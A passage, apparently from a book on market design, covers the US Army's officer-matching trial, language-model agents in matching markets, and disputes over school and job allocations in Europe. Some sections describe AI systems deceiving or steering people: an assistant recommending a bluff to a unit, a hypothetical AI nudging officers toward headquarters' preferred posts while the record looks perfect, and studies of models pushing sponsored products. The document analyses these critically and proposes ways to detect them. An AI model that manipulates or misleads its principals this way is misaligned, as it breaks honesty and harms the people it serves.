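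The gap is much larger between officers who got a job they had ranked and officers who did not. In September 2021 the first group was 14.5 percentage points more likely to still be in the Army, after adjusting for their market and background. This figure is not a reliable measure of the value of honouring preferences, because an officer who already plans to resign has little reason to put effort into ranking jobs. Davis and colleagues also warn against reading it as cause and effect.

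### New managers gained most

Career managers stay in the role for two or three years and handle one major marketplace a year, so just over half of those in the trial had never matched anyone before. In the markets these new managers ran, deferred acceptance raised first-year retention by 1.9 percentage points and promotions by 2.9 points, and the managers finished 6.5 days sooner. Experienced managers finished no sooner with the algorithm, and their officers were no more likely to stay or win promotion. In September 2020, soon after the moves, officers in the experienced managers' markets were 0.9 points less likely to be in the Army if the algorithm had been used.

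The algorithm plausibly saves beginners the most time, because without it they have to invent a method. Its effects on careers are less certain. The researchers also split the new managers' markets by how many officers units tended to rank. With the algorithm, two-year retention rose by 3.5 points where units ranked few officers and fell by 3.1 points where they ranked many. Both results are statistically significant, but there is no obvious reason why the algorithm would lower retention where units ranked many officers. Some of these differences between subgroups are probably noise.

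### Why the two methods gave similar results

In the markets that managers matched by hand, 45.5 per cent of matches paired an officer and a unit that had ranked each other first, about the same share as under deferred acceptance. The algorithm always makes such matches, and managers were told to try to make them, so nearly half of the officers would probably have received the same job either way.

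This would be good news if the officers and units truly liked each other best, but they may instead have coordinated their rankings by private agreement. Davis and colleagues looked for such coordination in how officers ranked identical jobs. Army units often advertise several jobs with the same description at the same base, and officers must rank each listing separately. An officer has no reason to prefer one of these listings to another, because the Army's orders name only the unit and location, and the unit decides on the exact job after the officer arrives.

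Suppose a unit lists two identical jobs and ranks an officer first for one of them. If the officer wants to join the unit but has heard nothing from it, they should pick that job about half the time. The researchers examined every case in which an officer's first choice was one of a group of identical jobs and the unit had ranked that officer first for at least one of the group. In over 90 per cent of these cases, the officer had picked a job for which the unit ranked them first. In 10,000 simulations of random picks, the highest rate was 44 percentage points lower. The pattern was much the same under both matching methods.

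The test shows that information was passing between officers and units. It doesn't show that anyone lied, since an officer gives up nothing by picking the right one of two identical listings. Some officers may have worked out which one to pick from the software's hint that a unit had ranked them.

The evidence that officers submitted false lists comes from surveys. When officers learned their assignments, only 69 per cent said they had ranked their true favourite first, with no significant difference between the two methods. In an earlier survey, while the market was still open, 84 per cent of officers in the manager-matched markets said they had done so, but only 24 per cent said their list always reflected their true preferences. Deferred acceptance raised that 24 per cent by 2.4 points. More than half admitted to ranking a job higher because units could see their top 10 per cent.

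Something similar may happen in the American residency match. Davis and colleagues cite Echenique and others, who found that 46 per cent of doctors in 2020 got their first choice even though doctors seem to want similar programmes. This is partly because doctors rank only hospitals that interviewed them. Several surveys also report that doctors and programme directors often discuss their rankings after interviews, which the match's code of conduct forbids.

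### How a private talk makes a false list pay

Officers can gain by misreporting their preferences even though deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for them. That guarantee applies only when everyone else's lists stay the same, and a conversation with a unit can change the unit's list.

Davis and colleagues illustrate this with three workers and three jobs. In a version with numbers, three officers each value post X at 10, Y at 8 and Z at 0. Units X and Z rank the officers at random. Unit Y wants people who want it, so it ranks anyone who puts Y first above anyone who doesn't, and breaks ties at random. If all three officers are honest, each has an equal chance of each post, which is worth 6 on average. If only one puts Y first, that officer is certain to get Y, which is worth 8.

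| How many of the other two officers put Y first | Average value of an honest list | Average value of putting Y first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 8 |
| One | 5 | 6.5 |
| Both | 5 | 6 |

Putting Y first is better in every row. But if all three officers do it, each again has an equal chance of each post, so they are no better off than if all had been honest.

The false list helps the officer here because Y is nearly as good as X. If Y were worth only 4, a lone officer who put it first would get 4 for certain, when an honest list would have given an average of 4.67.

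An officer could do better still by telling unit Y that it is the first choice and then listing X first anyway. If Y believes the officer and ranks them first, the officer has a one-in-three chance of X and is sure of Y otherwise, which is worth 8.67. Because the officer gains nothing by keeping the promise, an AI assistant that cared only about its officer's assignment would recommend this bluff.

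Human officers mostly seem unwilling to mislead units about how they will rank them. *Officer assignment in the U.S. Army* (2020), a post on the economist Alvin Roth's blog, quotes an email from Kyle Greenberg, an Army officer and one of the trial's researchers. According to Greenberg, units often press officers to rank them first and make their own rankings depend on the answer. Officers could say yes without meaning it, but most dislike doing so, perhaps because the profession values integrity or because they may one day have to work with the person they misled. So officers who give in to the pressure tend to keep their word and submit a list that doesn't match their real preferences.

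An officer who had been pressed to commit to a second choice later simulated thousands of such markets. Participants who refused private deals did worse than those who made them, and when everyone made deals, the results were about the same as under ordinary deferred acceptance. The simulation used invented preferences, so it isn't evidence of how the Army's market turns out, but it follows the same logic as the table.

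If private talks weaken the algorithm, it should work better where talking is harder. The researchers could not observe phone calls, so as a rough proxy they used the number of officers that a market's units tended to rank in other markets. Deferred acceptance raised two-year retention by 1.8 points where units ranked few officers, and so presumably interviewed few, but had no significant effect on retention where units ranked many. It also did more to get officers to rank honestly where units ranked few. This fits the explanation, though the odd results for new managers are a reason for caution.

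### The marketplace since the trial

The Army now uses deferred acceptance in all of these markets. Career managers have also told officers to list their true preferences, and before the 2021 marketplace the Army required everyone to agree not to ask the other side about its rankings. Even so, Davis and colleagues found more mutual first choices in the two years after the trial than during it.

Among officers who answered a survey, 66 per cent in 2020 and 58 per cent in 2021 said they had altered their preferences to try to secure such a match. The share whose listed first choice was not their true one was 30 per cent in the trial's deferred acceptance markets, 46 per cent in 2020 and 38 per cent in 2021, but the Army worded the question differently each year, so the trend is uncertain. Many of the false first choices were still jobs the officers ranked highly. In 2021, 21 per cent of officers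 had listed first a job that was really their second or third choice, while 5 per cent had listed first a job outside their true top ten.

In an article quoted in the same blog post, Greenberg, Mark Crow and Carl Wojtaszek proposed giving each officer a limited number of "market coins" to send to units, separate from the preference list. An officer could then show interest in a unit without changing a ranking, and the unit would know the interest meant something because the officer had few coins to send. The old signal was still in use five years later, when the Dental Corps Bulletin's *IPPS-A Marketplace Special Edition* (2025), a guide for Army dentists, explained that the software sends a green tick to the top 10 per cent of the units an officer ranks by hand. The guide also warns that a mutual first choice does not guarantee orders to that unit, since family needs and compassionate cases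 can take precedence.

A more drastic remedy is to stop asking units whom they want. In October 2024, Sherwood reported that the Army was piloting a market based only on the preferences of captains who had not yet held the key job expected at their rank. The Army mainly wanted to spare units from interviewing hundreds of officers in six weeks and to give junior officers more choice. The change also removes the motive for private deals, because a unit that submits no ranking has nothing to offer in return for first place on an officer's list.

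Officers' complaints in 2026 are mostly about the units and late changes. Prueitt (2026), in *From Participation to Domination*, draws on experience of running five marketplaces as a career manager. Officers described rushed interviews with people who didn't know the job, units that never replied, and units that broke the rules by asking to see past evaluations. In a March 2024 survey of just over 130 officers, 46 per cent felt that units were not genuine. The sample is small, but the result fits what Greenberg described four years earlier.

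The late changes come from headquarters, which reviews the list of jobs once while the market is open and again after it closes. For officers moving between April and September 2026, a recruiting page from the 101st Airborne Division lists November 5 as the closing date and November 12 to 17 for the second review. By then officers can no longer change their preference lists. Prueitt says that jobs changed dramatically in these reviews after officers had interviewed for them and discussed them with their families, and that nobody explained the changes well. Some changes are unavoidable when the Army is reorganising, but an officer who loses a promised job can't easily tell whether the Army needed the change or the unit was never serious about the promise.

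The Army has begun to make some agreements between officers and units official. *HRC Expands Retention Initiatives for Officers* (Sherwood, 2026) describes a programme that guarantees selected junior officers a return to the same division after their captains' course, in exchange for two more years of service. Commanders set the selection criteria. *US Army expands unit stability program for junior officers* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the programme began in 2025 with 35 first lieutenants and that the Army announced an expansion in June 2026. As with the cadets who offered longer service, an officer's request is a stronger signal of preference than one that carries no obligation, because the officer must agree to serve two more years.

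### Teachers and tax inspectors

Few other studies have measured what happens to an organisation after it changes how it assigns people. Davis and colleagues cite two that bear on the Army's results. In 2022 Davis studied Teach For America, which places new teachers in American schools, and concluded that a better-designed matching system can improve match outcomes. That study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that got the new system with the change in a group that didn't. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The Army trial didn't need this assumption, because the markets that got the algorithm were chosen at random, so its more modest results on retention and performance deserve more weight.

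Khan, Khwaja and Olken ran a randomized trial with property tax inspectors, published in 2019. In some groups, inspectors chose their postings in order of performance, best first, while in others the authorities assigned postings in the usual way. Productivity rose a great deal in the groups where performance earned an earlier choice.

The inspectors had a reason to work harder before anyone moved. An institution can get this benefit even if people are no better suited to the postings they choose, as long as they care where they go. The Army trial could not have detected this effect, because units already ranked officers with strong evaluations higher. Officers in every market could therefore improve their chances by performing well, whichever method matched them. The tax offices had no such rankings for inspectors to influence.

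Using choice as a reward has a drawback for headquarters, however. If everyone avoids the same postings, they go to the weakest performers, even though a remote clinic or a difficult tax district might need the strongest.

### What each view can claim

The Army trial does little to weaken the case for letting the institution's goal decide assignments. Nobody calculated outcome scores for the officers, so both methods may have fallen well short of headquarters' best matching, as the market did at Cowgill and colleagues' company. The method that gave officers jobs higher on their lists also did not make them perform better. But the trial doesn't show that officers would put up with having their preferences ignored. The 6.6 per cent who left in the first year had been through a system that tried to give them what they wanted, and there is no comparable figure for a system that didn't.

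Deferred acceptance saved time, reduced justified envy and did no detectable harm on average. For an institution that already collects preferences, that is enough to justify using it, even if the effect on retention turns out to be zero. Market designers also promise that officers can safely report their true preferences. That is true when a published priority such as a test score decides who comes first, because officers can't change it by lobbying a unit, but not when a unit can move an officer up its list in return for a promise. The trial is therefore better evidence for fixed priorities than for letting units rank people as they please.

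The constrained priority mechanism would also remove the reason for these deals, since it ignores units' rankings. Headquarters would then have to include in its scores whatever it wants to use of the units' knowledge of the job. The Army's reviews and manual changes already work a little like a minimum standard, except that officers can't see where the minimum is. The misreporting seen in the Army would do more harm to a weighted sum. If 31 per cent of officers don't put their true favourite first, an AI that adds up satisfaction from their lists will count many second or third choices as first choices.

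Separate assistants for officers and units would be very good at arranging mutual first choices, because an assistant can contact every unit in the market with almost no effort. The Army's ban on asking about rankings did not stop people from asking, and an assistant could hint at a ranking without stating it. A shared AI intermediary could instead pass only a few signals between the two sides, each requiring the sender to give something up. Officers and commanders could still call each other directly, so the intermediary would work best where units have no ranking to trade.

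## Whether language models change the results

Some medical students misreport their preferences even though honesty is safe, and some Army officers misreport theirs to win over units. An AI agent that fills in the preference list might avoid both problems or add mistakes of its own. It has to identify what its principal wants and then submit the list most likely to get it. Most experiments have tested only the second step, because the researchers gave each agent exact preferences.

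### Central rules and free bargaining

Hoshino and colleagues built small markets in which GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash played five applicants and the five employers, high schools or nurseries they applied to. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made gaming the system as easy as possible. In some markets the applicants submitted lists, and one of five central rules determined the matches. In others the two sides bargained by exchanging messages for up to 30 rounds, with partners either drawn at random or chosen by the applicants. The researchers ran each combination of model, market and preferences 100 times.

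The central rules usually gave better results. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86 per cent of runs in every setting, while bargaining with random partners never did so in more than 60 per cent. When applicants chose whom to approach, they reached a stable matching nearly always in a few settings, but in less than 70 per cent of runs in most. Personal assistants for officers would therefore probably still need a central rule to match them.

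The agents were also more honest than people. The comparison is closest for deferred acceptance and a variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, because the researchers reused instructions and preferences from an experiment with people by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten. The variant cancels any application that briefly held a place, caused someone else's rejection and then lost the place anyway. It then runs the procedure again. This can give some applicants a better place, but it also means an applicant can sometimes gain by lying.

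| Rule | Strategy-proof for applicants | Honest lists from agents | Honest lists from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Serial dictatorship in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% (different instructions) |

People were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted variant than under ordinary deferred acceptance, although only the ordinary rule is strategy-proof, meaning that applicants cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. The agents were more honest under the ordinary rule, as theory predicts. But they were not always more honest under strategy-proof rules. Top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect swap their priorities, is also strategy-proof, yet Gemini was less honest under it than under the efficiency-adjusted variant. GPT-5.2 generally showed the opposite pattern.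 It was also less honest when the market concerned jobs than when an otherwise identical market concerned schools, which should concern anyone who plans to use such agents for officers.

Some agents named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither, so part of their honesty may come from what economists have published about these rules. An institution that designs its own rule, as West Point did, could not rely on agents already knowing it. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because economists have also written a great deal about top trading cycles.

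Under the Boston mechanism, the agents often lied about their preferences, and in several roles lying usually got them an equal or better partner. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, lying often backfired. When profitable ways to game a rule are hard to find, the rule may work well enough with parents but fail with agents that search for them. However, these agents knew everyone's preferences, which only a shared intermediary would.

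### What to tell the agent

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested how the wording of an agent's instructions affects its choices. They deliberately used older models that still made mistakes: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Each model played a student applying to four schools, each with one place. The prompt gave the student's true preference order and the student's priority at each school, and added that most applicants seemed to favour certain schools. The best response under deferred acceptance was to copy out the true preference order.

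The researchers measured a model's errors as the share of school pairs it put in the wrong order, then added different pieces of text to the explanation of the rule.

| Text added to the prompt | Average ranking error |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| A statement that a rejection only sends you to your next choice | 0.2% |
| A description of what follows each acceptance or rejection | 1.7% |
| A request to think one rejection ahead | 7.8% |
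| A request to think two rejections ahead | 5.1% |
| A request to consider what others will do | 5.1% |
| A request to consider what others expect you to do | 9.1% |

The short safety statement removed nearly all the errors, while requests to plan ahead or guess others' beliefs made play worse overall, though the effect varied by model. A request to guess others' beliefs raised Gemma's error rate from 2.6 to 14.3 per cent, while Gemini did slightly better with both prompts about beliefs. A plausible explanation is that the extra material leads a model to strategise if it hasn't inferred that honesty is safe.

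An institution could easily add such a statement, but only if it is true. Under immediate acceptance it would be false, and an agent that relied on it would probably submit a poor list.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an obviously strategy-proof version in which the model answers one question at a time, such as whether a given school is the student's favourite among those left. GPT-4o and Gemini made no mistakes, but Claude 3.5 Haiku got 8.2 per cent of its decisions wrong, mostly by turning down its favourite school. These error rates are per decision, so they cannot be compared with the ranking errors in the table.

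### Explanations and choices

The auction experiments in the same paper give officers a reason to be cautious about judging an assistant by how well it explains its advice. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best bid is exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. The models wrote a short plan before each bid.

Explaining to the models why honest bidding is safe cut their average error from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans they wrote after reading the explanation repeated the principle. Prompting them to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2 to 43 per cent, but the average error barely moved, from $3.24 to $3.07. When a plan named a dollar amount, the bid almost always matched it closely. The plans therefore predicted a model's behaviour well, but were a poor guide to whether a change in its instructions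 had improved its choices. An institution that wants to know whether an agent gives good advice should compare the lists the agent submits with the best ones.

An appendix covers GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only in auctions. Their average error without help was three cents, so the safety statement had nothing to improve. But one rewording of the rules, which described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, raised Claude Sonnet 5's average error from zero to $8.70. In many of those cases, it had correctly worked out the best bid for a different kind of auction, in which winners pay what they bid. The rewording didn't affect the two GPT-5 models. It follows the menu descriptions that Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas designed to help people see that honesty is safe, so a description that helps people can mislead a capable model. An institution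 would need to test its wording on both people and models.

### From a paragraph to a preference list

Real officers don't give an agent a complete list of their preferences. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) tested whether a model could work out people's preferences from a short description in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*. They recruited 781 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants wrote a paragraph about the tasks they liked and disliked, then ranked 50 tasks shown in random order.

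Most people ranked their favourites and left much of the list as they found it. Sorting 50 shuffled items takes about 39 moves on average, but the final lists were only about 19 moves from their starting order. Even MBA students, who had more time and more at stake when they ranked 31 projects for a semester's work, left their lists partly unsorted, though to a lesser degree.

A language model then turned each paragraph into utilities. It assigned 1 to the participant's own first choice and 0 to the task that it judged to fit the description worst. It gave every other task a value between 0 and 1 by estimating which gamble on those two tasks the person would consider equally good, as in the earlier example of officer A. The resulting rankings were much closer to people's own than chance, and closest for people who had put more effort into sorting.

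The researchers simulated markets of 50 people and assigned tasks in three ways. Random serial dictatorship used people's own rankings. In a simple application game, each person applied for one task and a lottery settled any clash. The third method, the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism, used the model's utilities. Everyone got the same amount of artificial money and spent it on chances of getting each task, at prices that balanced demand with supply. Measured by the model's utilities, this method did best when many people wanted the same tasks.

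That result is partly circular, because the same utilities were used to make the matches and to score them. A model that estimated everyone's preferences wrongly could still appear to satisfy them perfectly. The participants' rankings were not a conclusive check either, because people had barely sorted the middle of their lists.

Rusak and colleagues therefore asked people to choose among the tasks that the three methods had given them. The 704 participants who returned two days later saw the tasks in random order, with no indication of which method had produced each one. When few people wanted the same tasks, about 45 per cent chose the task from the application game and about 35 per cent chose the one from serial dictatorship. When competition was heavy, the model's matches became noticeably more popular, but the largest share of participants chose the task from serial dictatorship.

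The follow-up avoids the circularity because the choices did not depend on the model's utilities. It doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that participants preferred the model's matches to simpler alternatives when competition was heavy. It also doesn't separate the effect of the model's estimates of people's preferences from the effect of the rule that used them, since nobody ran serial dictatorship on the model's rankings.

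Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, applied a similar idea to business students choosing five courses. Courses can complement or duplicate each other, so a student may find it hard to express a preference on a form. Instead, the student writes one description of their preferences, a language model uses it to answer many questions about which of two timetables the student would prefer, and a second program learns from the answers. Students received timetables worth 19.3 per cent more to them than the standard form alone would have given. When students answered 20 such questions themselves, the gain was 14.2 per cent.

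These students were simulated, so the researchers knew their true values, which avoids the circularity. But a language model wrote the students' descriptions from those values. The test therefore shows that one model can recover preferences from another model's prose, which may be easier than recovering them from a real student's. The courses also had unlimited places, so students didn't compete for them.

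In an army, the most promising use of a language model is probably to complete the lower part of officers' rankings of posts. The Army's headquarters filled in unfinished rankings partly at random, and a model that had read a paragraph from each officer could plausibly do better. Officers would still rank the posts they cared about most.

### Letting a model make the match

Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Preference Constraints*, asked language models to work out matchings themselves, using 369 college-admission problems with 5 to 20 students. In one set of problems with 5 or 10 students, QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason, found the stable matching that was best for the students 83 per cent of the time on its first attempt. Four models without that training did so at most 6 per cent of the time. Errors became more common as the number of students grew. These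 models are now well out of date, and an institution has little reason to match people this way, because a short program can run deferred acceptance without mistakes and an AI agent can run the program.

A model's judgement matters more where the rules leave room for discretion, as in compassionate cases and appeals. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' fairness judgements with those of 150 people. Each judged a series of cases in which four pirates divided ten items, and said whether they accepted their own share or wanted to swap. The models' answers matched individual people's answers only 55 to 67 per cent of the time. The most recent model, GPT-5.6-Terra, matched 61 per cent, less than the small and much older Phi-4.

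The models were stricter than people. They strongly favoured divisions in which nobody preferred someone else's share, and were much less willing to accept those that met weaker standards. They almost never agreed to a swap that would help another pirate at their own expense, though some people did. Han and colleagues examined the reasoning of three models and found that the standard they applied depended mostly on the question. When the models could see every pirate's share, they considered their own gain if asked about a swap and fairness if asked whether a share was acceptable.

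These models judged their own shares, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a model would divide posts among other people. They do suggest two possible problems to check for. If two officers want a post that only one can have, one will envy the other, and an AI that treats all envy as unfair would fail to account for who had priority. An AI might also decide an appeal differently depending on whether the officer asked for a swap or complained that the posting was unacceptable.

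### Models that favour whoever deploys them

The closest evidence on steering comes from shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested it with 2,012 people choosing books. When a conversational AI promoted sponsored titles, 61.2 per cent of people chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent of those who used ordinary search. Most did not notice the steering, and labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference.

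An officer has weeks to think about a posting, can ask colleagues and will live with the result for years, so steering would probably work less well than it does with books. But officers often know little about posts they have never seen, and the AI may be their main source of information. Steering would probably work best in the middle of the list, where officers have the weakest opinions.

People can partly defend themselves by asking for a comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) measured how often models recommended a sponsored option. Ten open models did so 47 per cent of the time on average, but only 1 per cent of the time when the user briefly asked for a comparison. For GPT-4o, the same request cut the rate from 45 per cent to zero, while the most effective change to the company's own instructions cut it only to 26 per cent. An officer could likewise ask for a table of every available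 post, though it would be less useful if the AI left out some posts or if headquarters had supplied flattering descriptions of those it struggled to fill.

### When the same AI writes the lists and matches them

No published experiment appears to have tested an AI that writes people's preference lists for an institution with its own view of who should go where, so the danger has to be inferred. The three-officer example shows how large it could be. Suppose the Army uses deferred acceptance with the units' rankings, and the AI influences only which unit each officer ranks first.

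| Changes to the officers' first choices | Result | Total outcome score | First choices on paper | True first choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A–Y, B–X, C–Z | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| A lists Z | A–Z, B–X, C–Y | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| A lists Z, B lists Y, C lists X | A–Z, B–Y, C–X | 24 | 3 | 0 |

The AI gains headquarters six points by talking A into a single change. Two more changes produce headquarters' favourite matching. The official record then looks perfect because, on the submitted lists, every officer got a first choice and nobody has justified envy. A and B actually got their last choices. The rule is still strategy-proof, but this doesn't protect officers from an adviser that changes their minds or misrecords their wishes.

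The AI could also do this unintentionally. Someone who writes "I'd like to be near my family" hasn't said how much career advancement they would give up for it, so the model has to guess. It might assume that a mother wants to stay close to home and a father doesn't. If an officer only asks about hospitals, it might record a need for one that the officer never meant to submit. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes a similar "dark pattern", or manipulative design, in which a model infers someone's preferences through conversation and uses them without the person realising. Rusak and colleagues' participants barely sorted the middle of their own lists, so few officers would probably check the middle of a list that an AI had written. Instead of guessing, the AI could ask officers to compare two posts at a time, choosing the comparisons it is least sure of.

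If the AI writes the units' lists as well as the officers', it can arrange the mutual first choices that officers and commanders now negotiate by telephone. An AI that controlled both sets of lists could fix the whole matching in advance this way, and the algorithm would only confirm it. Unlike the telephone calls, the AI's conversations can leave a record for an auditor to read.

An institution could look for steering in two ways. It could have a random group of officers complete their lists without the AI, then compare how high officers with and without it ranked the hard-to-fill posts. It could also use the blind choice from Rusak and colleagues' follow-up, showing officers a few posts without the AI's advice and checking their choices against their lists. The blind choice would reveal whether the AI had misunderstood or misrecorded an officer's wishes, but the random comparison is the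 better test of persuasion, because an officer the AI had persuaded might still believe its advice when choosing blind.

Prevention would be simpler. The AI that helps officers write their lists doesn't need access to headquarters' outcome scores or to information about which posts are short of applicants. Without that information, it would be much harder for the AI to steer officers towards the posts headquarters most wants to fill. A separate program could calculate each officer's chances and issue warnings by a published formula.

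## What makes people accept an allocation as legitimate

An AI intermediary can record an officer's wishes accurately, apply the rule correctly and still leave the officer convinced that the result is wrong. An allocation is legitimate when the people it affects accept it, or have good reason to accept it, even when they lose. People sometimes accept a bad allocation because they don't know how officials reached it, or reject a good one because they lost. Legitimacy is also separate from efficiency. In Amsterdam, families found a way to make the allocation of school places more efficient, but a court refused to allow it.

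### Why Amsterdam's families could not swap

Amsterdam's secondary schools have used deferred acceptance since 2015, according to Oosterbeek, Rozsos and van der Klaauw (2025). Most pupils had no special priority, so a lottery decided their order at each school, and in the first year every school held its own draw. *Simulatie analyse matching en plaatsing voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2015* (Gautier, de Haan and colleagues, 2015) found that 1,949 of the 7,510 pupils missed their first choice. Of these, 739 could have moved up their lists by swapping places in pairs or longer chains, and 614 would have reached their first choice.

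More than 30 parents went to court for permission to swap their children's school places. They asked the judge to treat the first year as a trial and apply the ban on swapping only from the next. Gautier and colleagues use an example with three pupils to explain what is wrong with the parents' case, which was appealing because a swap appears to help two children and hurt nobody. The three schools in the example, called North, South and West here, have one place each.

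| Pupil | Preference list | Lottery position at North | At South | At West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henk | North, South, West | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Piet | North, West, South | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Kees | South, North, West | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |

Henk and Piet apply to North, which keeps Piet. Henk then applies to South and displaces Kees. Kees applies to North and displaces Piet, who ends up at West. Henk is now at South and Kees at North. If they swapped, both would get their first choice and Piet would still be at West.

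But Piet also wanted North, and he had a better number there than Henk. Had he known that the city would allow swaps, he could have listed South second, won it from Henk and traded it to Kees for North. Because he listed his schools honestly, he ended up with a place at unpopular West, which nobody would trade for. Once swaps are allowed, nobody can truthfully tell parents that they lose nothing by listing schools in their real order of preference.

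The judge ruled against the parents that summer because swaps would harm pupils who were higher on the waiting lists, allowing them once would make the system unusable in future, and the rules had been clear. The argument about the future is the strongest. Piet's better number came from a draw, which gives him a weaker claim than a test score would, and he would lose only his place in the queue for North. A surprise swap also couldn't have spoiled the 2015 lists, because families had already submitted them. But a city that gives way once will struggle to convince the next year's parents that it won't do so again. Honest lists were worth protecting. De Haan, Gautier and colleagues (2023), in *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice*, found that deferred acceptance gave Amsterdam's pupils higher average welfare than a version of the Boston mechanism, under which pupils made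 strategic mistakes.

OSVO (2015), the association of the city's secondary school boards, objected that swaps would bypass the reserve lists and favour the families best able to arrange them. A newspaper had reported that parents were offering €20,000 for a swap. That report was based on a fake internet forum post, according to a reply to parliament in the Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications.

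The city then removed most of the demand for swaps by changing its lottery. *Amsterdam school choice* (2015) reported that each pupil would get a single lottery number for all schools from the following year. Gautier and colleagues had compared the old and new lotteries by running each 1,000 times on the 2015 lists.

| Average result | Separate lottery at each school | One number for all schools |
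|---|---|---|
| First choice | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| One of the top five choices | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| No school on the pupil's list | 0.9% | 1.6% |

When each pupil has one lottery number for all schools, pupils without special priority in effect choose in turn, so hardly anyone wants to trade afterwards. However, a pupil with a bad number has it at every school, and nearly twice as many pupils end up at a school they never listed. The change to one number therefore largely removed the most visible grievance, that of two disappointed classmates who would both be happy to trade, but slightly increased a less visible one.

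### France's public algorithm and private rankings

Parents in Amsterdam disliked a rule they knew, whereas applicants to higher education in France have fought over whether they may know the rule at all. Parcoursup, the national admissions platform since 2018, sends each application to the relevant course, where a committee ranks the candidates. According to a 2026 document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the platform's national algorithms are public. The committees generally use their own "local algorithms" to help sort hundreds or thousands of files. These are much less transparent and often go beyond the displayed criteria.

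Official bodies had trouble finding out what the committees did. The Defender of Rights, who handles complaints against public services, found no fully automated selection. That finding is weaker because most of the universities asked had not supplied the details, according to AEF info's *Le secret des délibérations du jury ne doit pas s'opposer à l'information* (2019). AEF info's *Parcoursup* (2020) reported that, according to the national Court of Auditors, some committees had considered which school a candidate came from. The auditors recommended publishing the local algorithms.

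UNEF, a students' union, challenged the law that kept secret the criteria and algorithms institutions used to assess applicants. In *Décision n° 2020-834 QPC* (2020), France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, relied on the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which gives society the right to hold public officials to account. It still upheld most of the secrecy, because this protected the admissions committees' independence and the authority of their decisions. Candidates could see the general criteria before applying, and could ask for the detailed criteria and the reasons for a refusal afterwards. No decision could rest on an algorithm alone. But the court held that once admissions were over, each institution must publish the criteria it had used and say how far algorithms had helped to apply them.

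The student union UNEF celebrated the end of opacity in *Parcoursup* (2020) and said that the algorithms themselves would have to become public. The judgment requires less, since an institution can report its criteria without revealing a formula. Courses now publish more than 11,000 such reports a year, according to a government reply in the Assemblée nationale, but the dispute has continued. Gilles Roussel, who chaired Parcoursup's ethics committee, said in News Tank Éducation & Recherche's *Parcoursup* (2024) that many possible improvements in transparency had not happened. In 2026, two members of parliament proposed a database of local algorithms and a clear statement of the stage at which each criterion counts, according to AFP's *Parcoursup, une réussite technologique mais un échec politique selon un rapport parlementaire* (2026). A bill in the Sénat would let every candidate see the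 criteria and methods.

Publishing criteria afterwards lets outsiders check a committee, and it helps next year's candidates if the criteria stay the same. It doesn't help candidates who have already applied without knowing what would count. The case for secrecy is also much stronger for a committee that reads and discusses files than for a formula that adds up grades, because a formula involves no deliberations to keep confidential. The court accepted parliament's view that the formula and the committee's deliberations could not be separated. An army could easily end up in the same position if it published its matching program while each unit's AI agent ranked officers by its own criteria.

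### Italian teachers and the right to an explanation

In 2015 and 2016 Italy's education ministry used software to place teachers under a national hiring and transfer plan. Some teachers could not find out why they had to move to distant provinces while colleagues with lower scores got posts nearer home. A teachers' union asked for the source code. In 2017 the regional administrative court of Lazio ordered the ministry to hand it over, because a description in ordinary language did not let the union check what the program had done.

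Italian judges disagreed about whether software should do this work. The Lazio court held in 2018 that software could not replace an official's judgement. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, considered automation well suited to sorting large numbers of cases by fixed criteria. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule like any other, which citizens must be able to understand and judges must be able to review in full. The ministry's procedure did not meet these requirements, and the teachers won. In judgment 8472 that December, the court added that a human must be able to check and overrule the result, and that the public body with the power to decide remains responsible for it.

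A union's expert needs the code to check whether the program followed the rule, but a teacher sent 800 kilometres from home needs an explanation of which rule determined her posting and who ranked above her. She might not learn either from reading the code.

### Doctors who lost in court and doctors in a lottery

A court can also uphold an allocation that hardly anyone accepts. In 2007 Britain introduced an online system, the Medical Training Application Service, to select junior doctors for specialist training. It scored them partly on short written answers. Many well-qualified doctors got no interview, and a security failure exposed applicants' personal details. Thousands of doctors marched in protest, the health secretary apologised, and in May the government dropped its plan to match applicants to posts by computer. The High Court rejected a challenge from RemedyUK, a doctors' campaign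 group, although the judge recognised that many junior doctors had a justified grievance. The doctors objected mostly to the scores, so a better matching algorithm would not have resolved their main complaint, because it would have used the same scores.

Britain has since stopped using scores to assign new medical graduates to their first posts. The UK Foundation Programme used to rank applicants by their performance at medical school and a test of professional judgement, but since 2024 it has ranked them at random. It goes through everyone in that order, granting first choices while places last, and only then considers lower choices. About three-quarters of applicants got their first choice in the first year, a few percentage points more than before.

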